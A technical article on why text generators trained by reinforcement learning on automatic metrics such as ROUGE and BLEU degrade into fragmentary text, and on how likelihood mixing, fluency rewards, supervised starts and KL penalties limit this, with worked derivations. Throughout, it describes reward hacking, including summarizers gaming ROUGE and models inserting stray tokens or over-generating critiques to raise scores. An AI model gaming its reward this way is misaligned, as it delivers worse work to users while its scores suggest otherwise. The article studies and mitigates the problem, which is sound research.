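# Keeping metric-trained text generators readable: likelihood mixing, fluency rewards, supervised starts and the KL penalty

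## Training on automatic metrics, and how the text goes bad

A text generator is a model that writes text, such as a translation, photo caption or news summary, one word at a time. Developers usually test such models with automatic metrics, formulas that compare the output with a text that a person wrote for the same input. Around 2015 researchers began to train on these metrics as well. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce the ones that earn a high reward. Scores rose, but in several cases the writing got worse. Researchers responded by adding anchors, parts of the training that keep a generator close to human-written text while it learns to score well.

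Metric exploitation means raising an automatic score without improving the text, or while making it worse. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gives an example from models trained to summarize news articles. One article reported that the driver Jenson Button missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. A model trained to imitate human summaries wrote five short, readable sentences about it, though one is the fragment "The Briton." and another wrongly places Button in Azerbaijan. This summary scored 41.58 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the human summary. After further training on a ROUGE score alone, a second model scored 50.00. Its summary opens well, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends in single words separated by full stops. Human raters also found this model's summaries the least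 readable of those they compared.

### Likelihood training

The imitating model learned by likelihood training, which teaches a model to give high probability to the next word of a human-written text. If $x$ is the article and $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_T$ are the words of the human summary, training minimizes the loss

$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. At each position the model receives the human's preceding words, whatever it would have written there itself. Researchers call this procedure teacher forcing.

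Perplexity, the standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is the exponential of the same loss averaged per word, $\exp(L_{ml}/T)$. It is effectively the number of words the model is choosing among. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), a good language model on one dataset had a perplexity of 50, while an untrained model would have one close to the vocabulary size, about 10,000.

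When it generates text in use, the model must build on its own previous words, including mistakes that training never prepared it for. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch between training and use exposure bias and argued that errors accumulate quickly along the output. An earlier remedy sometimes fed the model its own last word during training but kept the human's next word as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this target may not fit what the model has written. If the human wrote "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again.

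The damage from exposure bias is less certain than early papers assumed. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia text and had it continue openings written by people and openings it had generated itself. If errors accumulate, the human openings should lead to much better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening. With openings of 20 to 60 words, the ratio of the BLEU scores for the two kinds of continuation stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Scrambling the words of the human openings had a larger effect, with ratios of 1.06 to 1.10, but the model still often recovered and wrote passable text. He, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the loss is real but limited, and that it does not seem to grow as the text gets longer.

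Other work found more harm. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, partly blamed exposure bias for invented content in translations when the test text came from a different domain than the training text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors do accumulate and that perplexity doesn't measure this, understandably, since the usual perplexity calculation feeds the model human text at every step, as likelihood training does. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) treats exposure bias as a fault in the fine-tuning of current language models. The findings are compatible if the harm is small on familiar material and larger on unfamiliar material. In that case, exposure bias alone is a fairly weak reason to give up likelihood training on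 ordinary benchmarks.

The other complaint is that the loss is not the evaluation metric. Likelihood training scores one word at a time against one human text, but researchers report a metric computed on the whole output. Paulus and colleagues add that a good summary can take many forms. ROUGE allows for some differences in word order, which the likelihood loss does not. Ordinary gradient training cannot optimize the metric directly, because the metric counts matching words, and a tiny change in the model's parameters leaves the count for a given output unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow.

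### What BLEU and ROUGE count

Both metrics compare n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the human reference, for $n$ from 1 to 4. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short. ROUGE, which comes from summarization, emphasizes recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. Many papers report its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

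Suppose the reference is "the car failed before the race began" and the output is "a fault stopped the car on the grid". They share three words ("the" twice, and "car"). The output has eight words and the reference has seven, so precision is 3/8, recall is 3/7 and ROUGE-1 is 0.40. Two ungrammatical outputs have higher ROUGE-1 scores.

| Output | ROUGE-1 (F1) | ROUGE-2 (F1) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
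| a fault stopped the car on the grid | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| the car failed before the the race began | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| race the began car the before failed | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Longer n-grams catch the jumbled sentence in the last row. But they penalize the stutter in the middle row only mildly, and the fluent paraphrase far more than the stutter. Overlap measures resemblance to one particular text. It correlates with grammaticality when the outputs come from a model that already writes grammatically, but nothing in the formula preserves that correlation once a model is trained to maximize overlap.

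Researchers knew that the metrics were imperfect before anyone trained neural generators on them. In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. The metrics are still used. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on models that write and answer peer reviews, uses BLEU and ROUGE for evaluation, although part of the training reward comes from a learned similarity model.

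Training on one overlap metric can also lower another. In the headline-writing experiment of Ranzato and colleagues, training on ROUGE-2 raised that score from 13.01 to 16.22, but the model's BLEU was 5.80, below the 8.16 of the likelihood-trained model. This was an early sign that the model was fitting the ROUGE-2 formula. Ranzato and colleagues instead concluded that one should train on whichever metric the test will use.

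### Policy gradient, step by step

Reinforcement learning works without a slope because it needs only a number for each finished output. The type used here is policy gradient, whose basic algorithm is REINFORCE. One training step works as follows.

1. The model writes an output by sampling each word from its own probabilities.
2. The metric compares the output with the human reference and returns a reward $r$.
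3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$, an estimate of the reward the model would ordinarily get.
4. If the difference is positive, the update makes every word of the sampled output more probable in its place. If it is negative, the update makes those words less probable. The size of the change is proportional to the difference.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, set out the mathematics. The loss is the negative of the expected reward over outputs $w$ that the model samples, and its gradient is

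$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}[r(w)], \qquad \nabla_\theta L = -\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}\big[(r(w)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\big].$$

The reward appears only as a multiplier, so its derivative isn't needed. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled output. Its expected contribution is $b\sum_w \nabla_\theta p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one. The baseline reduces noise, but a single sample still gives a very rough estimate of the gradient, and one score for a whole text gives little information about any particular word in it. Each word's probability comes to reflect what that word adds to the score only over many samples.

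For each word, the REINFORCE update is the likelihood update with the sampled word replacing the human's word as the target, multiplied by the weight $r-b$. Likelihood training therefore always pulls the model toward words that a person wrote, whereas policy gradient pulls it toward words it sampled, provided they scored above the baseline.

Early systems differed mainly in the baseline. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression to predict the reward. Actor-critic methods, as Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, explain in their survey, train an entire second network to estimate the value of each choice. Rennie and colleagues proposed something simpler, which Paulus and colleagues then took over for summarization. The model writes a second output $\hat{y}$ by choosing the most probable word at every position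 (greedy decoding), and the reward of that output serves as the baseline for the sampled output $y^s$:

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x).$$

In this method, called self-critical training, a sample gains probability only if it scores higher than the model's greedy output, the text it would have written by default. If the fragmentary Button summary were the sample, the readable one the greedy output, and ROUGE-1 the reward, the sample would score higher by 0.500 − 0.416 = 0.084, and the update would make the fragments more probable.

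Self-critical training greatly improved scores on the metric it optimized. In one comparison by Rennie and colleagues, it raised CIDEr, an overlap metric for image captions, from 90.9 for the likelihood-trained model to 106.3. Later variants kept the scheme but changed the baseline again. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy output with the average reward of the other samples for the same input and got better results without extra computation. A captioning system in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) likewise uses the mean reward of its samples as its baseline. Any function that returns a number can serve as the reward. The library in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) includes ROUGE, BLEU and perplexity.

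### Why the text falls apart

Paulus and colleagues report that the most common fault of their ROUGE-trained model was short, truncated sentences toward the end of the summary. The way F1 is calculated may explain this. If an output of $c$ words has $m$ matches with a reference of $r$ words, its F1 is $2m/(c+r)$. Adding one more word raises the expected score whenever the chance that it matches is greater than $m/(c+r)$, which is half the current F1. The model was trained on ROUGE-L and averaged 39 on it, so another word was worth adding if it had roughly a one-in-five chance of extending the match. Words such as "in", "and" and "to" may well be that likely to match, and the formula has no extra penalty for an unfinished clause. Paulus and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their other observation that a ROUGE-2 reward produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum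 length and often stopped abruptly.

Recall without precision is even easier to exploit, because adding a word can never lower it. The same problem appeared when *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for recall of the points in human critiques. The model wrote too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as its reward rose. Switching to F1 did not fix this permanently, as the model began repeating identical critiques late in a long training run.

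Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, attributes a large reduction in this kind of exploitation to metrics that compare meaning instead of words, because a string of relevant words without fluent context no longer scores well. That seems right for the word salad of 2017, but learned rewards have failures of their own. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes translation models that answered in other languages when asked to translate into Chinese. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a language model trained on its own grading of its stories inserted non-English tokens into them. The first sentence of one story has a run of stray symbols where a number of years should be, although the prose around it is competent.

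Even a reward for grammar needs monitoring. *SAGA* (2026) uses a parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure, to reward models for grammatical sentences in Nordic languages. It then checks the output with a second parser built from different data. If the share of sentences that the first parser accepts exceeds the second parser's quality score by more than 0.20, *SAGA* concludes that the model is gaming the reward. Researchers in 2017 had no such second parser and relied on human raters and anchors.

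### The anchors

The supervised start begins reinforcement learning from a model already trained on likelihood, as Ranzato, Rennie, Paulus and their colleagues did. The mixed loss keeps the likelihood loss during reinforcement learning by minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses. Paulus and colleagues adopted it because the likelihood loss is itself a language model's loss and so might favor natural sentences. The fluency reward adds to the metric a term based on the probability that a language model gives to the generated text. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (2022) justifies one on the grounds that BLEU does not correlate with human scores for fluency. The KL penalty came later and became familiar through training from human feedback. It penalizes the model in proportion to its Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability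 distribution is from another) from a frozen reference model, usually the model from the supervised start.

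## What each anchor guarantees in theory

An anchor changes either the objective that training maximizes or the model that training starts from. We can find what this change guarantees by assuming that training succeeds completely and working out which model maximizes the objective. This ignores how hard that model is to reach, but it gives the exact share of gibberish that each method would allow at a given weight.

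### Four objectives and a small example

For a single input, such as one news article, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a complete output $y$ ($p_\theta$ in the earlier formulas). Let $P(y)$ be the share of human writers who would produce $y$, $\rho(y)$ the probability that a frozen language model gives to $y$, and $r(y)$ the score of $y$. In a KL penalty, $\rho$ is the reference model.

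| Method | Quantity that training maximizes |
|---|---|
| Supervised start | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$, beginning from $\pi=\rho$ |
| Mixed loss | $\omega\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\mathbb{E}_P[\log\pi]$ |
| Fluency reward | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\rho]$ |
| KL penalty | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$ |

The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ is the distribution from which outputs are drawn. The weight on the RL loss divided by the weight on the likelihood loss is $\omega$. Paulus and colleagues used weights of $\gamma$ for the RL loss and $1-\gamma$ for the likelihood loss, so $\omega=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in their notation. A larger $\omega$ weakens the anchor, whereas a larger $\lambda$ or $\beta$ strengthens it.

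The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. It averages $\log(p/q)$ using the probabilities of the first distribution, so the order matters. A forward KL puts the target first, as in $\mathrm{KL}(P\|\pi)$, and a reverse KL puts the model first, as in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)$.

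Now suppose that only three outputs are possible. A and B are readable summaries, and C is gibberish that happens to score highest.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $r$ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Human data $P$ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reference model $\rho$ | 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.001 |

With reward alone, the objective is a weighted average of the three scores, so it reaches its maximum of 0.50 only when the model writes C every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, so a better search procedure would only reach C sooner.

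Gibberish can outscore human text even on an overlap metric, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all writers would write "the car failed before the race began" and the other half "a fault stopped the car on the grid". Each sentence has a ROUGE-1 of 1 against itself and 0.40 against the other, an average of 0.70. The string "the car failed before the race began a fault stopped on grid" contains every word of both sentences and scores 0.74 against the first and 0.80 against the second, an average of 0.77.

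A model that cannot predict which reference the metric will use therefore gets the highest expected score by producing the string. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) uses decision theory to make the general point that the output with the highest expected reward, averaged over the texts people might write, need not be the text people are most likely to write. A model that has learned the human distribution perfectly finds only the most likely text if it picks its most probable output. This problem disappears on a training example with a single reference, where the human text scores 1 and nothing can beat it, but returns on a new article.

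### Likelihood as a forward KL

Split the logarithm in the forward KL from human data to the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)-\sum_y P(y)\log\pi(y).$$

The first sum does not depend on the model, and the second, with its minus sign, is the average likelihood loss, so minimizing the likelihood loss minimizes the forward KL. If the data contain one human text $y^*$ for the input, the first sum is zero and the forward KL equals $-\log\pi(y^*)$, the loss from the previous section.

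The likelihood term strongly protects human outputs, because the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for A or B falls toward zero. C adds no term to the sum, because $P(C)=0$. The loss penalizes gibberish only because probabilities must add up to one, so any probability given to C is taken from A and B. If C takes a share $\varepsilon$ and A and B shrink in proportion, the forward KL is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, whatever C is. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) criticized likelihood training for treating all wrong outputs as equally wrong, however close they are to the human text.

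A reverse KL to a reference model does depend on how improbable the gibberish is.

| Share of outputs that are C | Forward KL from human data | Reverse KL, if $\rho(C)=0.001$ | Reverse KL, if $\rho(C)=0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.76 | 6.21 |

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, used the same asymmetry to explain why likelihood-trained models sometimes generate text that nobody would write. When a model is too simple to match the data, minimizing the forward KL spreads its probability over everything people write and also over text they never write. Minimizing the reverse KL instead makes the model avoid unlikely outputs, so it misses some of the less common things people write.

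For text, the two KLs also differ in where the preceding words come from. Because a model writes one word at a time, the chain rule of probability breaks either KL into a sum over positions. In the forward KL, the words before each position come from human text, which causes exposure bias. The likelihood loss therefore has no term for what should follow a breakdown such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." In the reverse KL, the preceding words come from the model's own output, so a KL penalty does have such a term. How useful that term is depends on how sensible the reference model is after such an opening, and the reference model also learned from human text.

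### What the mixed loss allows

The optimum of the mixed loss follows from ordinary constrained maximization. At the best model, moving a little probability from one output to another must bring no gain, so every output in use has the same marginal value $\mu$:

$$\omega\, r(y)+\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)}=\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{P(y)}{\mu-\omega\, r(y)}.$$

For C the fraction $P/\pi$ is absent, so its marginal value is $0.50\,\omega$, and C gets no probability while this is below $\mu$. When $\mu=0.50\,\omega$, A has probability $0.6/(0.10\,\omega)=6/\omega$ and B has $0.4/(0.05\,\omega)=8/\omega$. These sum to one at $\omega=14$, which is where C enters. For larger $\omega$, C takes the remainder, $1-14/\omega$, and at $\omega=28$ it makes up half of the model's output.

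In general, the threshold is $\sum_y P(y)/(r(C)-r(y))$, so halving every gap between the scores doubles it. If the gibberish scored only slightly better than the human text, the mixed loss would exclude it even at a high ratio.

Past the threshold, the human outputs lose probability slowly, and at a ratio of 1,000 they still have 1.4% in total. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies language models that settle on a single strategy during reinforcement learning, derives an optimum of the same form for a forward-KL anchor to a reference model. The total probability of all strategies except the top-scoring one is at most the anchor's weight divided by the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies, times the share that the reference model gives to those other strategies. A forward KL can therefore delay the collapse to one strategy, but a large enough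 reward gap will overcome any fixed weight.

### A KL penalty is a fluency reward plus an entropy bonus

Splitting the logarithm in the reverse KL gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\rho(y)-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\rho]+H(\pi).$$

The term $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model, which is zero when it always writes the same output and largest when it spreads its probability evenly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity as a lemma. A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ is therefore a fluency reward with weight $\lambda=\beta$ plus an entropy bonus with the same weight. This equivalence is exact only if the fluency reward uses the log-probability of the whole text under the same model $\rho$. Many fluency rewards instead average the log-probability over words or use a separate language model.

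Without the entropy term, the objective is the average of the adjusted scores $r(y)+\lambda\log\rho(y)$, and the best model puts all its probability on the output with the highest adjusted score. The log reference probabilities $\log\rho(y)$ are −0.511 for A, −0.919 for B and −6.908 for C.

- A beats B when $0.40-0.511\lambda>0.45-0.919\lambda$, which means $\lambda>0.05/0.408\approx0.123$.
- B beats C when $0.45-0.919\lambda>0.50-6.908\lambda$, which means $\lambda>0.05/5.989\approx0.0083$.

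So the model writes only A when $\lambda$ is above 0.123, only B when it is between 0.0083 and 0.123, and only C below that. Over most of the range, a fluency reward eliminates the gibberish, which a KL penalty never does. But it also eliminates one of the readable outputs, and a small change in $\lambda$ near a threshold can switch the model entirely from one output to another.

Huszár reached the same decomposition by asking what makes text look natural to a human judge. He assumed that judges dislike surprising text, which gives $-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log P]$ as the quantity to minimize, and noted that a model could minimize it by always producing the single least surprising text. Adding entropy prevents this and turns the objective into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|P)$. He considered this objective ideal but impractical, because $P$ is known only through samples and the divergence is infinite if the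 model can produce any text outside them. A KL penalty avoids the problem by replacing $P$ with a trained model. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) tried the objective with and without the entropy term on melodies and molecules, and pointed out that only the version with entropy has a varied optimum.

An entropy bonus alone does not anchor the model. If $\rho$ gave the three outputs equal probability, the KL penalty would reduce to an entropy bonus, and at $\beta=0.05$ the optimal model would produce C 67% of the time.

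### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty has a closed-form optimum:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a short proof. Write out the reverse KL from any model $\pi$ to this $\pi^*$ and substitute the formula:

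$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\log Z .$$

Multiplying by $-\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The left side is the training objective. On the right, $\beta\log Z$ is constant and the other term is never positive, so the objective is maximized exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$.

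At $\beta=0.05$, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ for A, B and C are in the ratio $1:e:e^2$. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 1.085 and 0.0074, which sum to 1.692, so C's share of the total is 0.4%. At $\beta=0.01$, the ratio is $1:e^5:e^{10}$ and the products are 0.6, 59.2 and 22.0, so C's share is 27%.

The table compares these results with those for the other anchors. Dividing the mixed objective by $\omega$ shows that $1/\omega$ plays the same role as $\beta$, so each row uses matching weights.

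| Weight ($\beta=\lambda=1/\omega$) | KL penalty: A / B / C | Mixed loss: A / B / C | Fluency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.6% / 52.2% / 0.2% | 47.5% / 52.5% / 0% | all B |
| 0.05 | 35.5% / 64.1% / 0.4% | 30% / 40% / 30% | all B |
| 0.01 | 0.7% / 72.4% / 26.9% | 6% / 8% / 86% | all B |
| 0.005 | 0.0% / 1.8% / 98.2% | 3% / 4% / 93% | all C |

When the anchor is strong, the KL penalty and the mixed loss give nearly the same result, because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when two distributions are close. At weights of 0.05 and 0.01, the KL penalty suppresses gibberish much better than the mixed loss. At 0.005 it fails almost entirely to do so, and the mixed loss keeps more of the human outputs. The fluency reward always selects the output that is most probable under the KL penalty at the same weight, because both rank outputs by $r+\beta\log\rho$.

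Two outputs can be compared without computing $Z$. *GARDO* (2025), on image generators, uses the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

to explain how metric exploitation survives a KL penalty. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the score alone decides between them, and a wrong score favors the worse one. The anchor therefore works against exploits that the reference model finds improbable, and does little against a fluent summary that pads its ROUGE score with likely words.

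The exploit's probability under the reference model matters only through its logarithm. In the example, C overtakes B when $\beta$ falls below 0.0083. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million, a thousand times less, the crossing point would fall only to 0.0039. The anchor is stronger on long texts because log-probabilities add up over words. If each of 50 words of gibberish had a log-probability two units lower than a word of readable text, the same 0.05 advantage in score would outweigh the penalty only when $\beta$ fell below 0.0005.

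Multiplying by $\rho$ also has drawbacks. Every output that the reference model allows keeps some probability, and language models give some probability to any string, including gibberish. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, notes that as $\beta$ goes to zero the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the reference supports, which for a language model means no restriction at all. Good outputs that the reference model rarely produces also stay rare, which *SAGE* (2026) aims to fix in training on problems with checkable answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with such right-or-wrong rewards, a KL penalty in either direction leaves the best model short of full correctness, so an anchor does harm even when the reward is sound.

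The two directions also differ in training runs. In *ARMOR* (2026), raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL that the penalty measures, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, a sign that the model had stopped producing some of what the reference model writes. In the example, A falls from 60% of the output to under 1% at $\beta=0.01$. Whether dropping such outputs does harm depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions on mathematics problems and found that the reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful.

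### Why a supervised start guarantees nothing by itself

Starting from a likelihood-trained model adds no term to the objective, so the optimum is still to output C every time. The supervised start can protect readability only if training stops before the model reaches that optimum.

Training began with supervised learning mainly because reinforcement learning would otherwise fail to start. Norouzi and colleagues observed that a randomly initialized model almost never samples an output with a useful reward, so the updates have nothing to reinforce. Sampling also gives some accidental protection against unreadable outputs that score well, because policy gradient can only reinforce outputs the model has sampled. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a particular output each time, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 samples.

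An idealized case shows how that protection wears off. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, describe a family of training methods that work in rounds, each with a KL term that ties the new target to the current model. With the entropy weight at zero and a weight $\kappa$ on the KL term, one round sets

$$\pi_{n+1}(y)\propto\pi_n(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa},$$

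provided that the model can fit the target exactly. Starting from $\rho$, the model after $n$ rounds is proportional to $\rho\,e^{nr/\kappa}$, which is the KL-penalty optimum with $\beta=\kappa/n$. With $\kappa=1$, the model writes C 0.4% of the time after 20 rounds, 27% after 100 and 98% after 200.

In this idealization, a supervised start with early stopping is equivalent to a KL penalty whose weight shrinks as training continues. The KL term in each round does not stop the weight from shrinking, because it measures distance from a model that also changes during training. In training from human feedback, the KL penalty uses a fixed reference model, so more training brings the model closer to a fixed optimum.

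### Where the example stops applying

In the example, training can set the probability of each output separately. A neural network computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters, so an update for one text changes the probabilities of others. Training on a human sentence in which a noun follows "the" also makes "the the" less likely in summaries of unrelated articles. The likelihood term therefore lowers the probability of gibberish in a real network, even though gibberish does not appear in its formula. Experiments are needed to show by how much. Paulus and colleagues trained at a ratio of 624, at which the mixed loss in the example would produce 98% gibberish, and their summaries were readable.

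Sharing parameters across prompts can also worsen metric exploitation, now called reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares a model that shares its parameters across all prompts with one that has separate parameters for each prompt. Under plain gradient descent, sharing suppressed hacking to 5% of the model's output at one end of the range of settings and spread it to all of the output at the other. The model with separate parameters stayed below its starting level of hacking throughout.

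In one setting from the same experiments, where sharing limited the exploit, raising the KL penalty $\beta$ to 0.3 pulled the model back to its starting mix of good and hacked answers, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. An anchor to a reference model helps only if the reference model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

Several papers of the period tried to derive likelihood training and reward training from a single principle. Norouzi and colleagues began with the distribution

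$$q_\tau(y)\propto e^{r(y,y^*)/\tau},$$

which gives each output a probability according to its score against the human text $y^*$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the probability spreads beyond the best-scoring output. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q_\tau)$. Likelihood training minimizes a forward KL from a distribution that puts everything on $y^*$, which is what $q_\tau$ becomes at zero temperature if $y^*$ has the top score.

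Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) keeps the forward KL direction but raises the temperature. It samples outputs from $q_\tau$ and trains on them by maximum likelihood, as if they were human-written. Unlike policy gradient, it does not sample from the model being trained, and it can start from random parameters.

RAML and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning have the same optimum, $q_\tau$, and neither includes a reference model, so the choice of reward is the only anchor. In the three-output example, with $\tau=0.05$, $q_\tau$ gives C a probability of 67%. Norouzi and colleagues used the negative of the edit distance as the reward. The edit distance is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to reach the human text, so the human text always scores highest.

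In speech recognition, the share of wrongly recognized sounds fell from 22.18% to 19.89% at the best temperature, 0.9, where almost every training target contained errors. In English-to-French translation, average BLEU rose from 36.50 to 36.91 at a temperature of 0.85 and declined at higher temperatures. Norouzi and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so it is unclear whether training on corrupted sentences affects readability.

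Ma and colleagues found a gap in the theory when the data contain two different human texts for the same input. RAML then has two conflicting targets, and they showed that the model converges to an average of the two, which approximates a distribution ranked by expected reward. A version that matches this distribution exactly would give the twelve-word string about the car a higher probability than either human sentence, because the string has a higher expected ROUGE-1. Their experiments showed a milder effect in the same direction. RAML did better than likelihood training on the task metrics, but likelihood training reproduced the human answer exactly more often.

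### Alpha-divergence training

Koyamada, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Sequence Model Training via α-divergence Minimization*, joined the two directions with a dial. The α-divergence

$$D^{(\alpha)}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big\{1-\sum_y\pi(y)^{\alpha}\,q(y)^{1-\alpha}\Big\}$$

approaches the forward KL of RAML as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and the reverse KL of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning as $\alpha$ goes to 1. In between, each output contributes to the update in proportion to $\pi^{\alpha}q_\tau^{1-\alpha}$, a geometric mean of the model's probability and the reward-based one.

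This differs from the mixed loss, which adds the two kinds of update. When $\alpha=0.5$ and the model in the example still equals the reference model, the geometric mean gives C only 4.5% of the total weight, because C is rare under the model. An equal-parts sum of the two distributions would give it 33%. C's low weight is temporary, because every value of $\alpha$ has the same optimum, $q_\tau$, and C's weight grows as the model moves toward $q_\tau$. Koyamada and colleagues note that in practice, however, different values of $\alpha$ often lead to different solutions.

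The gains over likelihood training in German-to-English translation were small. With beam search, which tracks several candidate translations at once, BLEU was 28.26 for likelihood training, 28.35 for RAML and 28.49 for $\alpha=0.5$. A longer treatment, *Alpha-Divergence Bridges Maximum Likelihood and Reinforcement Learning in Neural Sequence Generation*, repeated each setting five times. The best fixed $\alpha$ was 0.4, with an average BLEU of 28.65 against 28.15 for likelihood training. Large fixed values did worse than likelihood training, but raising $\alpha$ gradually during training made up much of the difference. That supports the usual practice of making the reward dominant only after the model has learned to write.

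Tan and colleagues fitted likelihood training, RAML and a form of policy gradient into their family of methods by changing the reward and two weights. Likelihood training corresponds to a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the human text and minus infinity for anything else. Under likelihood training alone, the optimum gives the gibberish output C no probability. The weakness described earlier appears only when a second reward favors C, because the mixed loss then weighs that reward against the likelihood of A and B and has no term that penalizes C directly.

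### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the closed-form optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model $\rho$ is the prior, a belief about which texts are plausible before considering the reward. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against B are 1 to 399. At $\beta=0.01$, the evidence multiplies them by $e^5\approx148$, giving posterior odds of about 0.37 to 1.

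To make the analogy exact, they shift the rewards so that none is positive and treat $e^{r(y)}$ as the probability that $y$ counts as optimal. Conditioning on optimality then gives the posterior $\pi^*$. KL-penalized training is a form of variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that can't be computed directly. It searches the models a network can represent for the one with the smallest reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

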